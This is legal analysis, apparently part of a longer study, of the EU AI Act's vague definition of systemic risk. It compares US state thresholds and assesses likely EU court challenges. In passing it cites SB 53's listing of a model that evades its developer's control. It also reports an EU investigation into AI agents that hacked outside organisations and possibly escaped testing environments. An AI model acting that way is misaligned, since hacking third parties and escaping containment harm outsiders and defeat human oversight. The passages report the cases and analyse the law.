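| 10 companies, 2 years | 20 | €34 million | €27 million |
| 10 companies, 5 years | 50 | €40 million | €63 million |
| 10,000 companies, 2 years | 20,000 | €4.03 billion | €24 billion |

The rule costs €27 million more to write and saves €1 million on each assessment, so it pays for itself after 27 assessments. Ten companies doing one assessment a year each would take 2.7 years to get there. If the rule goes out of date after two years, it costs more than it saves. Ten companies is a realistic figure, because the experts who led the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties.

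This supports the open wording, but a standard becomes clearer as courts and authorities apply it, and ten providers will produce few decisions. Negligence is fairly predictable because courts have decided thousands of cases about it. If the AI Office settles most questions with providers in confidential dialogues, years could pass before it publishes a decision on how much risk is acceptable.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires beforehand than if someone decides this after they have acted. This matters a great deal when the harm is severe and irreversible. After a biological attack, a judgment on how much risk the provider should have accepted would do little to help the victims.

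Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from the amount of detail in the law. A short provision can settle a question in advance and so give providers more certainty. For example, the EU could prohibit the release of any model that raises amateurs' success rate in a specified biological test by more than 10 percentage points. Someone would have to choose that number before the models were released.

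### Why precise rules can be uncertain

Critics of the Act tend to assume that more precise wording would make it more certain. In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite accepts that precise rules can make law more certain in simple, stable fields, but proposes a different method for complex, changing ones. The legislature first defines binding overarching principles, including one against tax avoidance, and then writes more detailed rules. If a rule conflicts with a principle, the taxpayer must follow the principle and use the rule only to help apply it.

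A binding principle could make the law on AI more certain. Suppose the law prohibited models that help to "design" a dangerous pathogen. One model cannot design anything but is very good at finding suppliers that sell the necessary materials without checking the buyer. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as design. The legislature might add a rule on suppliers, then another on laboratory equipment, and each new rule would raise questions about how it fits with the others. A binding principle that models must not make biological attacks considerably easier would cover this model from the start.

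Similarly, the Act sets a broad duty and the Code supplies the details. But Braithwaite's method depends on a principle with enough content to settle a dispute. Under a typical principle against tax avoidance, an artificial arrangement whose only purpose is to save tax will fail. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks gives no comparable indication of when a provider's efforts are inadequate.

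Open wording does not prevent avoidance either. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) uses "creative compliance" to mean following the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose, and notes that principles face the opposite criticism, that they let firms get away with doing the minimum. To avoid a precise rule, a company has to find a gap in it, but under Article 3(65) it can simply claim that a risk is not "significant", which may be harder to disprove.

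### Regulation through dialogue

Black wrote about financial regulation in the United Kingdom, where the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was moving from detailed rules towards principles. Under this approach, the regulator and the firms use regular contact to work out what a principle requires. Black argues that the approach needs mutual trust, firms that want to do more than the minimum, and a regulator that communicates its goals clearly and enforces them predictably.

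The AI Office's compliance dialogues resemble this approach, but some of Black's conditions are missing. The office has not stated its goals for acceptable risk, and enforcement is too recent for anyone to know whether it will be predictable. Trust is harder to judge, since most of the largest Western developers signed the safety chapter but Meta did not. Black calls trust the ultimate paradox of this approach, because dialogue can help build trust but works only if some already exists.

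Black found that open wording can discourage innovation, although its defenders expect it to encourage innovation by letting companies choose new and better ways to comply. Firms that do not know what the regulator will accept may become conservative. To avoid a fine, a provider might choose the test its competitors use, even if it underestimates biological risk, and leave a better test untried.

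The financial crisis damaged the reputation of the British approach. A parliamentary committee concluded that the FSA appeared to have "systematically failed in its duty as a regulator" over the bank Northern Rock, but it was criticising the FSA's supervision, not the wording of its principles. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, observes that detailed rules did not do much better in the crisis. Ford, in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, concludes that principles are risky without an effective regulator, but still prefers them to a rush towards more rules.

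These studies imply that the AI Office's competence matters at least as much as the text of Article 55. They do not show that providers should have only principles to follow. Black recommends combining principles with detailed rules, and the FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages while the FSA was promoting its new principles-based approach.

### From principles to rules for frontier AI

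Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this literature to the most advanced AI. They recommend starting with high-level principles, supervising developers closely and urgently building up the regulator's expertise, then making the law more specific as good practices emerge. They state seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that more rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

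| Assumption | How well it fits the EU in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Well |
| Many safety practices are still new | Less well than in 2024, since the Code now describes a full procedure |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Fairly well, because they have the models, the staff and the money |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Well |
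| Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly, because the AI Office can now demand information |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Well for test methods, badly for the acceptable level of risk |
| Developers can cope with uncertainty | Well for the largest, less well for a small company with an efficient model |

The assumption about judging practices is the most doubtful. An official can often recognise a good test without being able to invent one, but judging a risk limit takes much the same knowledge and values as setting it. This would apply to the AI Office if it had to decide whether Alder, the invented provider, was right to set its limit at an increase of 30 percentage points. Leaving the limit to Alder therefore saves the office little work, and it delays the decision on how much risk is acceptable.

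Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles, and one they suggest is that risks should be "reduced to an acceptable level". Article 55 does not include even that standard, so the Act's duty to mitigate is vaguer than the starting point they recommend.

They also think some requirements can already be specific, such as the categories of information that developers must report. Regulation can also develop from rules to principles. In the United States, nuclear regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later adopted a more principle-based approach. Starting with rules required a regulator that had expertise from the beginning, and the EU had no such regulator when it passed the Act.

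The law will become more specific "over time" only if someone adds the detail, and Article 55 does not require the Commission to define acceptable risk by any date.

### Large firms, late answers and avoided decisions

Dialogue can give the largest companies too much influence. Griffin (2025) argues in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* that the DSA's vague risk duties will favour the multinationals they are meant to control. The duties gradually get their meaning from guidance, codes, auditing standards and consultants, all of which powerful companies have the resources to influence. Griffin also thinks that the language of risk favours technical expertise and makes political conflicts look like technical problems.

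Most providers of models with systemic risk are large, so size gives them less of an advantage over each other than it gives large platforms over small ones. The public and civil-society groups have more to lose, because they do not attend the AI Office's meetings with providers.

However, detailed law can also create political risks. Griffin notes that governments can abuse prescriptive rules on online media. If a law listed exactly which kinds of persuasion an AI model must refuse, a government could use the list against its critics. A precise limit on help with biological weapons would be much harder to abuse. The best degree of precision may therefore differ between systemic risks.

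Another objection is that providers may learn what the law requires only when the Commission fines them for breaking it. According to Black, lawyers have made the same complaint about principle-based financial regulation. EU courts accept open wording if its application is reasonably foreseeable, so such a fine may be lawful. It can still be unfair to a provider that chose its limit carefully and told the AI Office about it months earlier.

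The Commission could avoid most of this unfairness by announcing a new limit first and fining providers only for what they do afterward. The public would lose little protection, since the Commission could still immediately require safeguards for a dangerous model.

Defenders of open wording also have to explain why the legislature left so much undecided. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, give two general reasons for poorly specified policy problems in the EU. Policymakers may not fully understand a complex technology, and they have to reach consensus among governments with different interests, which is easier with abstract wording.

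AI was developing too fast for the legislature to measure the risk, which was a reason to wait for a better understanding of it. But that speed does not explain why the legislature set no limit on the risk that people should have to accept. Suppose researchers could prove that a model raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 2%. The EU would still have to decide whether Europeans should accept the extra percentage point, and further research could not settle that question.

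### Definitions that count deaths and dollars

California and New York have shown that a legislature can put numbers in such a definition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

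- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature first passed defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. Later amendments changed the threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages, to match California's law rather than to reflect a discovery about AI.

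Under California's SB 53, a risk of three deaths or $10 million in damage is clearly too small to count, but a provider in the EU has to guess whether the same risk is "significant". SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This gives developers a clearer basis for comparison than the AI Act's requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

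The numbers leave some uncertainty. "Material" and "meaningful" are open-ended terms too, and the thresholds concern the size of the harm, not its probability. A developer whose model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people still has to decide whether that risk is material. Each large developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the safety framework it has to publish. California's law is therefore clearer than the EU's about which risks count, but not about how far developers must reduce them.

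The drawback of this precision is that both states leave out discrimination, privacy violations, environmental damage and election manipulation. They also leave out harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model for 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

The EU could use similar numbers for deaths, injuries and economic damage. They would work less well for fundamental rights, because the number of people affected does not measure how badly each person was treated.

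The state laws also impose lighter consequences. They mainly require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act has the vaguer definition, although legal certainty normally requires more clarity when penalties are heavier.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

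On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

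No authority has published a decision on whether a model that can find such weaknesses meets any of these definitions. The author applied the definitions to reach the answers below, assuming that the developer releases the model.

| Text | Is the risk covered? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) of the AI Act | Probably | Whether the risk spreads "across the value chain" |
| The Code's list | Yes, for signatories | "Cyber offence" is on the list |
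| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Usually not | Whether the model carries out the attack itself |

Under the AI Act, the risk seems specific to high-impact capabilities, since neither human experts nor earlier models had apparently found these weaknesses. Its effect on the Union market depends on the weakness. A practical attack on a common algorithm would have an enormous impact, because cryptography protects payments and private communications. But a real weakness may be of no use to an attacker. If it reduced the work needed to break a code from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁷, the work would be halved but the attacker would still have no realistic chance of finishing it.

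The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat does not settle the question either, because the definition includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects and criminals or governments might develop a practical attack later.

The value chain condition causes the most difficulty. The harm would spread through every product that uses the weak algorithm, whether or not the product contains an AI model, and attackers who knew the method might not need the model at all. On the strict reading of this condition, the risk would therefore fall outside Article 3(65). The looser reading is more sensible and would include the risk, because other companies' products built on the model would offer the same capability.

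Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, which requires them always to assess cyber offence, so they do not have to resolve the argument about the value chain. A mathematical weakness is not quite the same as a software vulnerability, but the Code mentions vulnerabilities only as an example of how a model might enable large-scale cyberattacks.

Thieves who used an AI model to break a payment system's encryption could easily steal more than $1 billion. But both state laws would probably cover this risk only if the model might carry out the attack on its own. If people planned and carried out the theft, the model would not have helped with one of the listed weapons, evaded anyone's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight.

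The Californian definition fairly clearly excludes the theft, which is a bad result for a law about catastrophic risk. The theft would exceed the numerical threshold, but the model would not have done anything on the definition's closed list. This supports the claim that legislators cannot predict how AI will cause harm, but it gives them no reason to avoid setting a threshold for harm.

### How the definition could be redrafted

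Tomić and Štimac propose defining a changing technology by the features that stay the same. An octopus, for example, can change its colour and shape, but it always has three hearts and eight limbs. Their proposal concerns AI systems, which they divide into decision models, data and interface design. Extending it to systemic risk would mean defining the harm precisely and leaving open how it comes about.

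For example, Article 3(65) could cover any risk that a model's advanced capabilities considerably increase the chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than €1 billion in damage, "by whatever means". This wording would cover a practical attack on cryptography and remove the argument about the value chain. "Considerably" would still be vague. The EU would also need a separate category for fundamental rights, or the definition would have the same gap as the state laws.

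Earlier proposals to limit the definition to the frontier of capabilities, or to remove that limit, would change which kinds of risk count but would not specify how large a risk has to be.

Another option is a closed list that the Commission can amend. The AI Act already has one for high-risk AI systems in Annex III, which the Commission can change by delegated act using criteria set by the legislature. A similar annex could list the Code's four specified risks, making them law for every provider, including those that have not signed the Code.

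Such a list would be slower to change than it sounds. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission also has to want a change. It can already adjust the compute threshold but has apparently not done so, although many more models now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU could reduce this problem by letting the Commission notify individual providers of a new risk before it amends the list. A provider would have to assess the risk from the day of the notice, and the Commission could not fine it for ignoring the risk earlier. The Act already works this way when the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. However, someone must notice the danger first, and the provider usually knows most about its own model, so providers would also need a duty to report serious new risks they discover.

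A **safe harbour**, which protects a company from penalties if it takes specified steps, would leave the definition unchanged. It is stronger than a presumption of conformity, which the Commission can rebut. For example, the Commission could announce that until the end of 2028 it will not fine a provider for accepting biological risk if its model raises volunteers' success by less than 10 points in a specified test.

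Alder's model scored 15 points in its test, which is within Alder's own limit of 30 but too high for the safe harbour. Alder would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would know before release that it had to defend its decision or improve its safeguards. A provider whose model scored 8 points could release it without fear of a fine on this ground.

Providers might aim for 9.9 points or tune their safeguards to that particular test. The Commission would therefore have to let the safe harbour expire, and deny it to any provider that knew the test missed something important. It would also have to keep its power to restrict a dangerous model, since protection from a fine should not entitle a provider to keep that model on the market.

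Unlike a new definition or an amendable list, a safe harbour of this kind would probably not require the Parliament and the Council to change the Act. The Commission could put it in guidelines, which would limit its own discretion over fines, but it would first have to choose a number and defend it in public.

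## Whether a court would strike the provisions down

The EU courts would probably uphold Article 3(65) and Article 55, but they might well cancel a fine based on them. A provider could argue that the provisions breach legal certainty, and that the legislature left companies and the Commission to make political choices it had to make itself. Andrea Palumbo, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, has developed the second argument for both the AI Act and the DSA.

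### How the question reaches a court

A provider can no longer challenge the AI Act directly. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows about two months to bring an action to annul an EU measure, and for the Act that period ended in 2024. A provider would also have had to show that the Act concerned it directly and individually, which is very hard with a general law.

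A provider can still challenge the provisions indirectly. If the Commission designates a provider's model or fines the provider, the provider can ask the General Court, which hears such cases first, to annul that decision. In the same case, it can argue under Article 277 TFEU that the provision behind the decision is unlawful, which is called a plea of illegality. If the plea succeeds, the court refuses to apply the provision and annuls the decision. The provision formally stays in force, though the Commission could hardly keep using it. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

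A plea of illegality can succeed only against a provision that the contested decision applies or has a direct legal connection with. A fine for breaching Article 55 would clearly have such a connection with that article. The connection is less certain for a designation, because a designation only classifies the model as one with systemic risk, and the Article 55 duties follow from that classification.

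Amazon faced the same problem when it challenged its designation under the DSA. The Commission argued that Amazon was really attacking the duties of very large platforms, and that these duties had no direct legal connection with the designation. The General Court let Amazon challenge the designation rule on the ground that it triggers those duties. The Commission won the case but has appealed on this point, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If its appeal succeeds, an AI provider may have to wait for a fine before it can contest Article 55.

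National courts can also raise the question. For example, a hospital might rely on Article 55 to sue a provider for damages after a cyberattack, and the provider might reply that the article is invalid. If the national court thinks the provider may be right, it has to ask the Court of Justice under Article 267 TFEU, because it cannot declare an EU law invalid itself. *Intertanko* and *Rosneft* both reached the Court this way. Such cases will be rare for Chapter V, because only the Commission enforces it. A provider also cannot use a national court to reopen a Commission decision that it could clearly have challenged in time.

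A provider normally has to comply while its court challenge is pending, which can take years. In September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this six months later. The Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023, and more than three and a half years later the company apparently still has no final judgment.

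### No challenge yet under the AI Act

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have challenged the systemic-risk rules in court. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a designation or a fine under Chapter V that a provider could contest. Court cases of any kind about generative AI are new in the EU. Pliauškaitė describes the first one to reach the Court of Justice in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a round-up of 3 December 2026.

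The first challenge may come from the hacking incidents that led to the information requests of August 2026. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If a court interpreted the Act as not covering such incidents, it would annul any fine without deciding whether Article 55 is valid.

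### Zalando and the missing counting method

The nearest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its site, but only the part for other sellers counts as an online platform.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains why the Commission could count all of the more than 83 million people who used Zalando's site each month. Zalando estimated that only about 30 million of them saw other sellers' offers, based on the value of what those sellers sold, but it could not tell which visitors had seen the offers. For some products, the page looked the same whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after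 choosing a size.

Zalando also pleaded that the rules breached legal certainty, because the DSA does not prescribe a method for counting users. The General Court rejected this on 3 September 2025. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives its main reasons:

- Legal certainty does not require rules to remove every doubt about their interpretation.
- The DSA leaves the method open because platforms differ. Each one has to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users.
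- The Commission could have adopted a delegated act on counting and had not done so, but this did not make the rules unlawful.
- It did not matter that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, gives more detailed instructions for a similar count.

Zalando had also complained that other companies counted differently. The General Court suggested that this might show those companies were not complying properly, rather than that the law was defective.

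Most of this reasoning would help the Commission in a case about the AI Act. A provider could point out that the Commission has not named any benchmarks for high-impact capabilities or published guidelines on what a systemic risk is, but under *Zalando* such gaps do not by themselves make a law unlawful. California's more precise definition would probably not help the provider either. If two providers reached opposite conclusions about discrimination, the Commission could reply that one of them had made a mistake.

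But Zalando knew that the DSA required it to count the people exposed to other sellers' information, and that the threshold was 45 million, even if it did not know how to count them. A provider applying Article 3(65) of the AI Act has to choose a method of assessment and also decide how large an impact must be to qualify as "significant".

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Legal certainty is one of the appeal's six grounds, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The company told Courthouse News that it would keep arguing for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions".

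The General Court has since taken the same position in another case. Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat, also argued that the designation rules were unlawful. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) reproduces the judgment of 14 October 2026, whose opening list of issues includes legal certainty. Germany, the Parliament, the Council and the free-speech organisation Article 19 supported the Commission. The court dismissed the action, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*.

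### Amazon and the freedom to conduct a business

Amazon based its case on Charter rights rather than legal certainty, arguing that the designation rule breached its freedom to conduct a business, right to property, freedom of expression, the confidentiality of its information and the principle of equal treatment. The General Court (2025) rejected all these claims on 19 November 2025, but it agreed with Amazon on one important point.

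The court held that the rule interferes with the freedom to conduct a business because the duties it imposes may cost a lot, change how a company is organised or require complex technical solutions. A very large platform's duties include assessing its risks, paying for an independent audit, giving researchers access to data and paying the Commission a supervisory fee. An AI provider could show a similar interference from Article 55 without much difficulty, especially as it may have to keep a finished model off the market.

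It is harder to show that the interference is unjustified. The EU legislature has broad discretion when it makes political, economic and social choices and has to assess complex facts, so the court will find a measure disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. Amazon could not win merely by showing that a milder measure was possible. The court added that consumer protection can justify serious economic harm to some companies, and preventing biological attacks would presumably justify at least as much.

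Amazon argued that online marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on each other and so do not form a system. The General Court replied that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, not risks that arise because marketplaces belong to a system.

Legal scholars disagree about how far this departs from the financial meaning of systemic risk. The DSA Observatory, a research project, sees a break with that meaning. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, thinks the court rejected only the requirement of interconnection. In his view, the DSA still resembles financial supervision because it singles out companies whose size makes them dangerous, acts before harm occurs and receives lenient review from the courts. The AI Act also fits that description, except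 that it selects companies mainly by their models' capabilities.

Amazon's argument and the court's answer would not carry over directly to the AI Act, because Article 3(65) requires that a risk can spread "across the value chain", a condition the DSA does not contain. *Amazon* therefore does not settle whether a risk has to pass through other companies' products.

Amazon's advertising rules prohibited political campaigns, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, and the court also took these precautions as support for the view that marketplaces can carry such content. It added that effective checks in the past do not rule out harm in the future. By the same reasoning, a provider that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens could hardly argue that it had not foreseen any biological risk.

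Amazon also complained that the Commission had underestimated the costs when it proposed the DSA. The court replied that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were not in the 2021 proposal, so the impact assessment published with that proposal can hardly have covered them. After *Amazon*, that omission alone is unlikely to make the rules unlawful.

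The judgment gives less guidance on vagueness. A German e-commerce association that supported Amazon complained that several of the duties "remain vague". The court said only that the association had not shown that this imprecision stopped the duties from helping consumers. But a vague duty may well help consumers even if a company cannot foresee what it requires. Amazon did not dispute that the duties were "provided for by law", so the court did not need to examine how precisely a law must define them. A provider could challenge Article 55 on both grounds without contradicting the judgment.

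Amazon has appealed too, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided any of these appeals.

Platforms have had more success against the Commission's own measures. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok persuaded the General Court to annul the decisions that set their supervisory fees. They won because the Commission should have laid down the method of calculation in a delegated act, not because the DSA was unclear. MHC's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* notes that the court avoided the harder questions about the method, including whether the Commission may base the fee on a whole group of companies.

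### Why a number is easier to defend

Courts find a numerical threshold easier to uphold because they can see that it applies to everyone in the same way. They ask only whether the number is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate, not whether it is the best one. A threshold of 45 million users is defensible under that test because a platform that reaches a tenth of the population can plausibly do more harm than a small one.

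A numerical threshold also limits what the parties can dispute. Zalando's figure was 30 million and the Commission's was 83 million, but better data about visitors could have shown who was right. A dispute about whether 200,000 lost jobs are a "significant impact on the Union market" would be about what the words mean, so no data could settle it.

The AI Act's compute threshold has the same advantages as the DSA's user threshold. If a provider whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP challenged its classification, the court could largely follow *Zalando*. The two laws can apply to the same company. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). To do so, it had to establish how many people in the EU use ChatGPT. But OpenAI could not work out from a user count which systemic risks it has to assess under either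 law.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act should be compared with Article 34 of the DSA, which lists the systemic risks that platforms must assess. The list includes illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. Though vague in places, it names more of the risks than Article 3(65) does. Stanescu points out that the General Court did not explicitly decide in *Amazon* whether the list is exhaustive, so even under the DSA a company cannot be sure that it has considered every category of risk.

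*Amazon* also offers a useful argument for providers. When the Commission prepared the DSA, it considered "qualitative" criteria, such as a platform's effect on society, instead of a simple user count. It rejected them because judging each case separately could lead to legal uncertainty and take longer. A provider could quote this reasoning against Article 3(65), which consists almost entirely of qualitative criteria. That would show the EU knew about the problem, but it would not prove the definition unlawful, since a law can be less certain than the alternatives and still be certain enough to be lawful.

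### Whether the Act hands political choices to companies

Palumbo's objection does not depend on whether a provider can understand the law. He asks who is allowed to decide what it means. Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, argues that the systemic-risk rules in the AI Act and the DSA may conflict with the EU treaties. The argument has three premises:

1. Only the EU legislature may make political choices.
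2. Deciding what threatens interests such as public security or "society as a whole", and how to weigh them against other interests, is a political choice.
3. The AI Act leaves this choice to providers and the Commission.

If all three are true, the legislature has given away a power that it had to keep.

**Only the legislature may make political choices.** This premise comes from a line of cases that began with *Meroni* in 1958. Meroni, an Italian steel company, had to pay into a scheme for subsidising imported scrap metal. The High Authority, which then supervised Europe's coal and steel industries, had let private bodies run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's.

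Article 290 TFEU now contains a similar limit. The legislature may authorise the Commission to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In Case C-355/10 (2012), the Court annulled a Council decision that, among other things, let border guards at sea search ships and detain people. These powers affected fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to decide on them itself.

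The premise is therefore sound, but the Court does not apply it to every choice with political consequences. In *Short Selling* (2014), the United Kingdom challenged the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, which is a way of betting that a share price will fall. The regulator could use the power if, for example, something threatened the stability of the financial system. The Court upheld the power. Financial stability is also an open-ended idea, but the legislature had set conditions on the power's use, and any ban had to be temporary.

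**Deciding what threatens society is a political choice for some risks but not others.** Nobody seriously disputes that a biological attack would threaten society, so a provider that puts biological weapons on its list is not making a political choice. Listing unemployment would be a political choice, because parties disagree about how to weigh customers' gains from automation against employees' losses.

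The premise is strongest on how much risk people should have to accept, because the legislature partly decided which risks count but didn't decide what level is acceptable. Palumbo also objects that the Act lacks objective criteria for managing systemic risks. A court can check whether a provider competently estimated the chance of an attack, but the Act sets no standard for deciding whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 is too high.

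In practice, the Act largely leaves the choice to providers and the Commission, but it is doubtful whether this amounts to a delegation in the legal sense. The private bodies in *Meroni* exercised a public authority's power over other companies, which had to pay what the scheme demanded. A provider that sets its own risk limit decides only how it will behave and cannot impose that limit on a competitor.

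Treating every open-ended duty as a delegation would put much ordinary law at risk. EU data protection law, for example, lets companies process personal data for a "legitimate interest" if people's rights do not outweigh it, and companies must do this weighing themselves before they process the data. In *Poland*, the Court let platforms choose the tools they use to identify which uploads to block, even though this limits users' freedom of expression.

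Palumbo could reply that the effects matter more than the form, because people who never agreed to a provider's risk limit or safeguards have to live with the result. That makes the provider's decision more like a public one than a shop's decision about how often to mop the floor. But the platforms in *Poland* also made decisions about other people's rights, and the Court relied on the limits and safeguards in the law. A court would probably ask whether the AI Act contains enough of these, without treating the provider as holding a delegated power.

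The premise is more convincing when it concerns the Commission, because the Commission exercises public power. In most cases it would only be applying the Act to a provider, subject to review by the courts, and authorities routinely interpret vague words when they apply a law. The difficulty would be greater if the Commission adopted common rules under Article 56(9) that set a maximum acceptable increase in biological risk for every provider. A provider could then argue, relying on *Meroni* and Article 290, that this was an essential choice for the Parliament and the Council. It could also argue, as Meta and TikTok did, that the Commission had used the wrong kind of act, since Article 56(9) provides only for an implementing act.

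The two grounds therefore call for different remedies. If the Commission published exact limits, providers would have much less reason to complain about legal certainty, but Palumbo's objection would grow stronger, because the Commission would openly be making the political choice. The legislature would have to amend the Act to answer both objections fully.

No EU court appears to have applied *Meroni* to a company's duty to manage its own risks, and Amazon did not raise the point. Palumbo makes a serious argument about democratic control, but the courts would have to extend the case law considerably to accept it.

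### One designation and two fines

How well each ground works depends on what the Commission has done to the provider. The table applies both grounds to three decisions the Commission might take against Alder, the invented provider.

| Decision | Legal certainty | Political choices left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Designation of Alder's model | Weak | Weak |
| Fine for not assessing a risk that the Code names | Usually weak | Depends on whether the legislature named the risk too |
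| Fine for not assessing a risk that no official text names | Strong | Stronger than in the other two cases, but untested |

If Alder challenges the designation of its model and the model has passed the compute threshold, the court can follow *Zalando*. If the Commission has instead relied on the vague criteria in Annex XIII, Article 49 of the Charter does not help Alder, because Alder's extra duties begin only with the designation. Alder would do better to argue that the Commission applied the criteria wrongly or gave poor reasons.

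Palumbo's ground adds little here, because the legislature chose the criteria and assessing a model's capabilities is mostly technical. Alder could try to challenge Article 3(65) in the same case, particularly if the Commission had rejected its argument that its model presented no systemic risks. Whether it could also challenge Article 55 may depend on the Commission's appeal in *Amazon*.

If Alder were fined for never testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks, it would almost certainly lose a challenge to the fine. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, and Recital 110 mentions offensive cyber capabilities. A professional with good legal advice would have known to assess this risk, even without signing the Code. The political-choice argument fails too, because the legislature itself gave offensive cyber capabilities as an example.

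The answer is different for risks that signatories only have to consider under the Code. If Alder examined its model's energy use and concluded that this was not a systemic risk, it followed the Code. The Commission would then be fining Alder for reaching the wrong conclusion, and Alder could reply that no rule stated which conclusion was right. Alder could add that independent experts, not the legislature, put environmental risks on the list, since they appear in the Code but not in Recital 110.

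Suppose Alder followed every step of the Code and released its model, and within a year companies across the EU used the model to replace 200,000 office workers. Suppose the Commission then fined Alder for not assessing unemployment as a systemic risk, although no official text names it as one.

This is Alder's strongest case because it lacks almost everything that led courts to uphold vague provisions in the earlier judgments. Earlier decisions had made the outcome foreseeable in *Cantoni* and *AC-Treuhand*, and the courts in *Rosneft* and *Intertanko* could rely on definitions, examples or a familiar legal concept. Alder has no judgment, earlier decision or official example that mentions employment. The fine also means that the stricter test for penalties under Article 49 applies.

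The Commission could still respond that Article 3(65) covers harm to "society as a whole" and that Recital 110 mentions "economic security". It could also cite the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, which includes effects on the labour market. But that taxonomy is not legally binding, and if every risk on such a list were foreseeable in the legal sense, a provider could never finish its assessment.

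Palumbo's ground is also strongest here. Someone had to decide that the harm to the employees outweighed the benefit to everyone else. Neither the legislature nor the drafters of the Code did, so the Commission would have done so for the first time in the decision that punished Alder.

Even so, Alder could win without the court striking anything down. The court could hold that Article 3(65) does not cover unemployment, which would fit its practice of preferring interpretations compatible with the Charter. It could also accept that unemployment is covered but cancel the fine because Alder could not have known this or had not been negligent. The definition would remain in force in each case, and if the court had accepted that it covers unemployment, the next provider could not argue that it had no way of knowing.

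To hold the definition itself unlawful, the court would have to find it unclear in far more than a few borderline cases. That would be difficult, because most providers would agree that the definition covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

A fine for accepting too much risk would raise similar problems to the fine over unemployment. If Alder had kept to its own limit for biological risk, the Commission could not cite any official text that set a lower one. Unless the Commission could fault Alder's safety margin, the court would have to decide what "mitigate" means in Article 55, and Alder would have a good argument that it should not be fined for failing to predict the court's answer.
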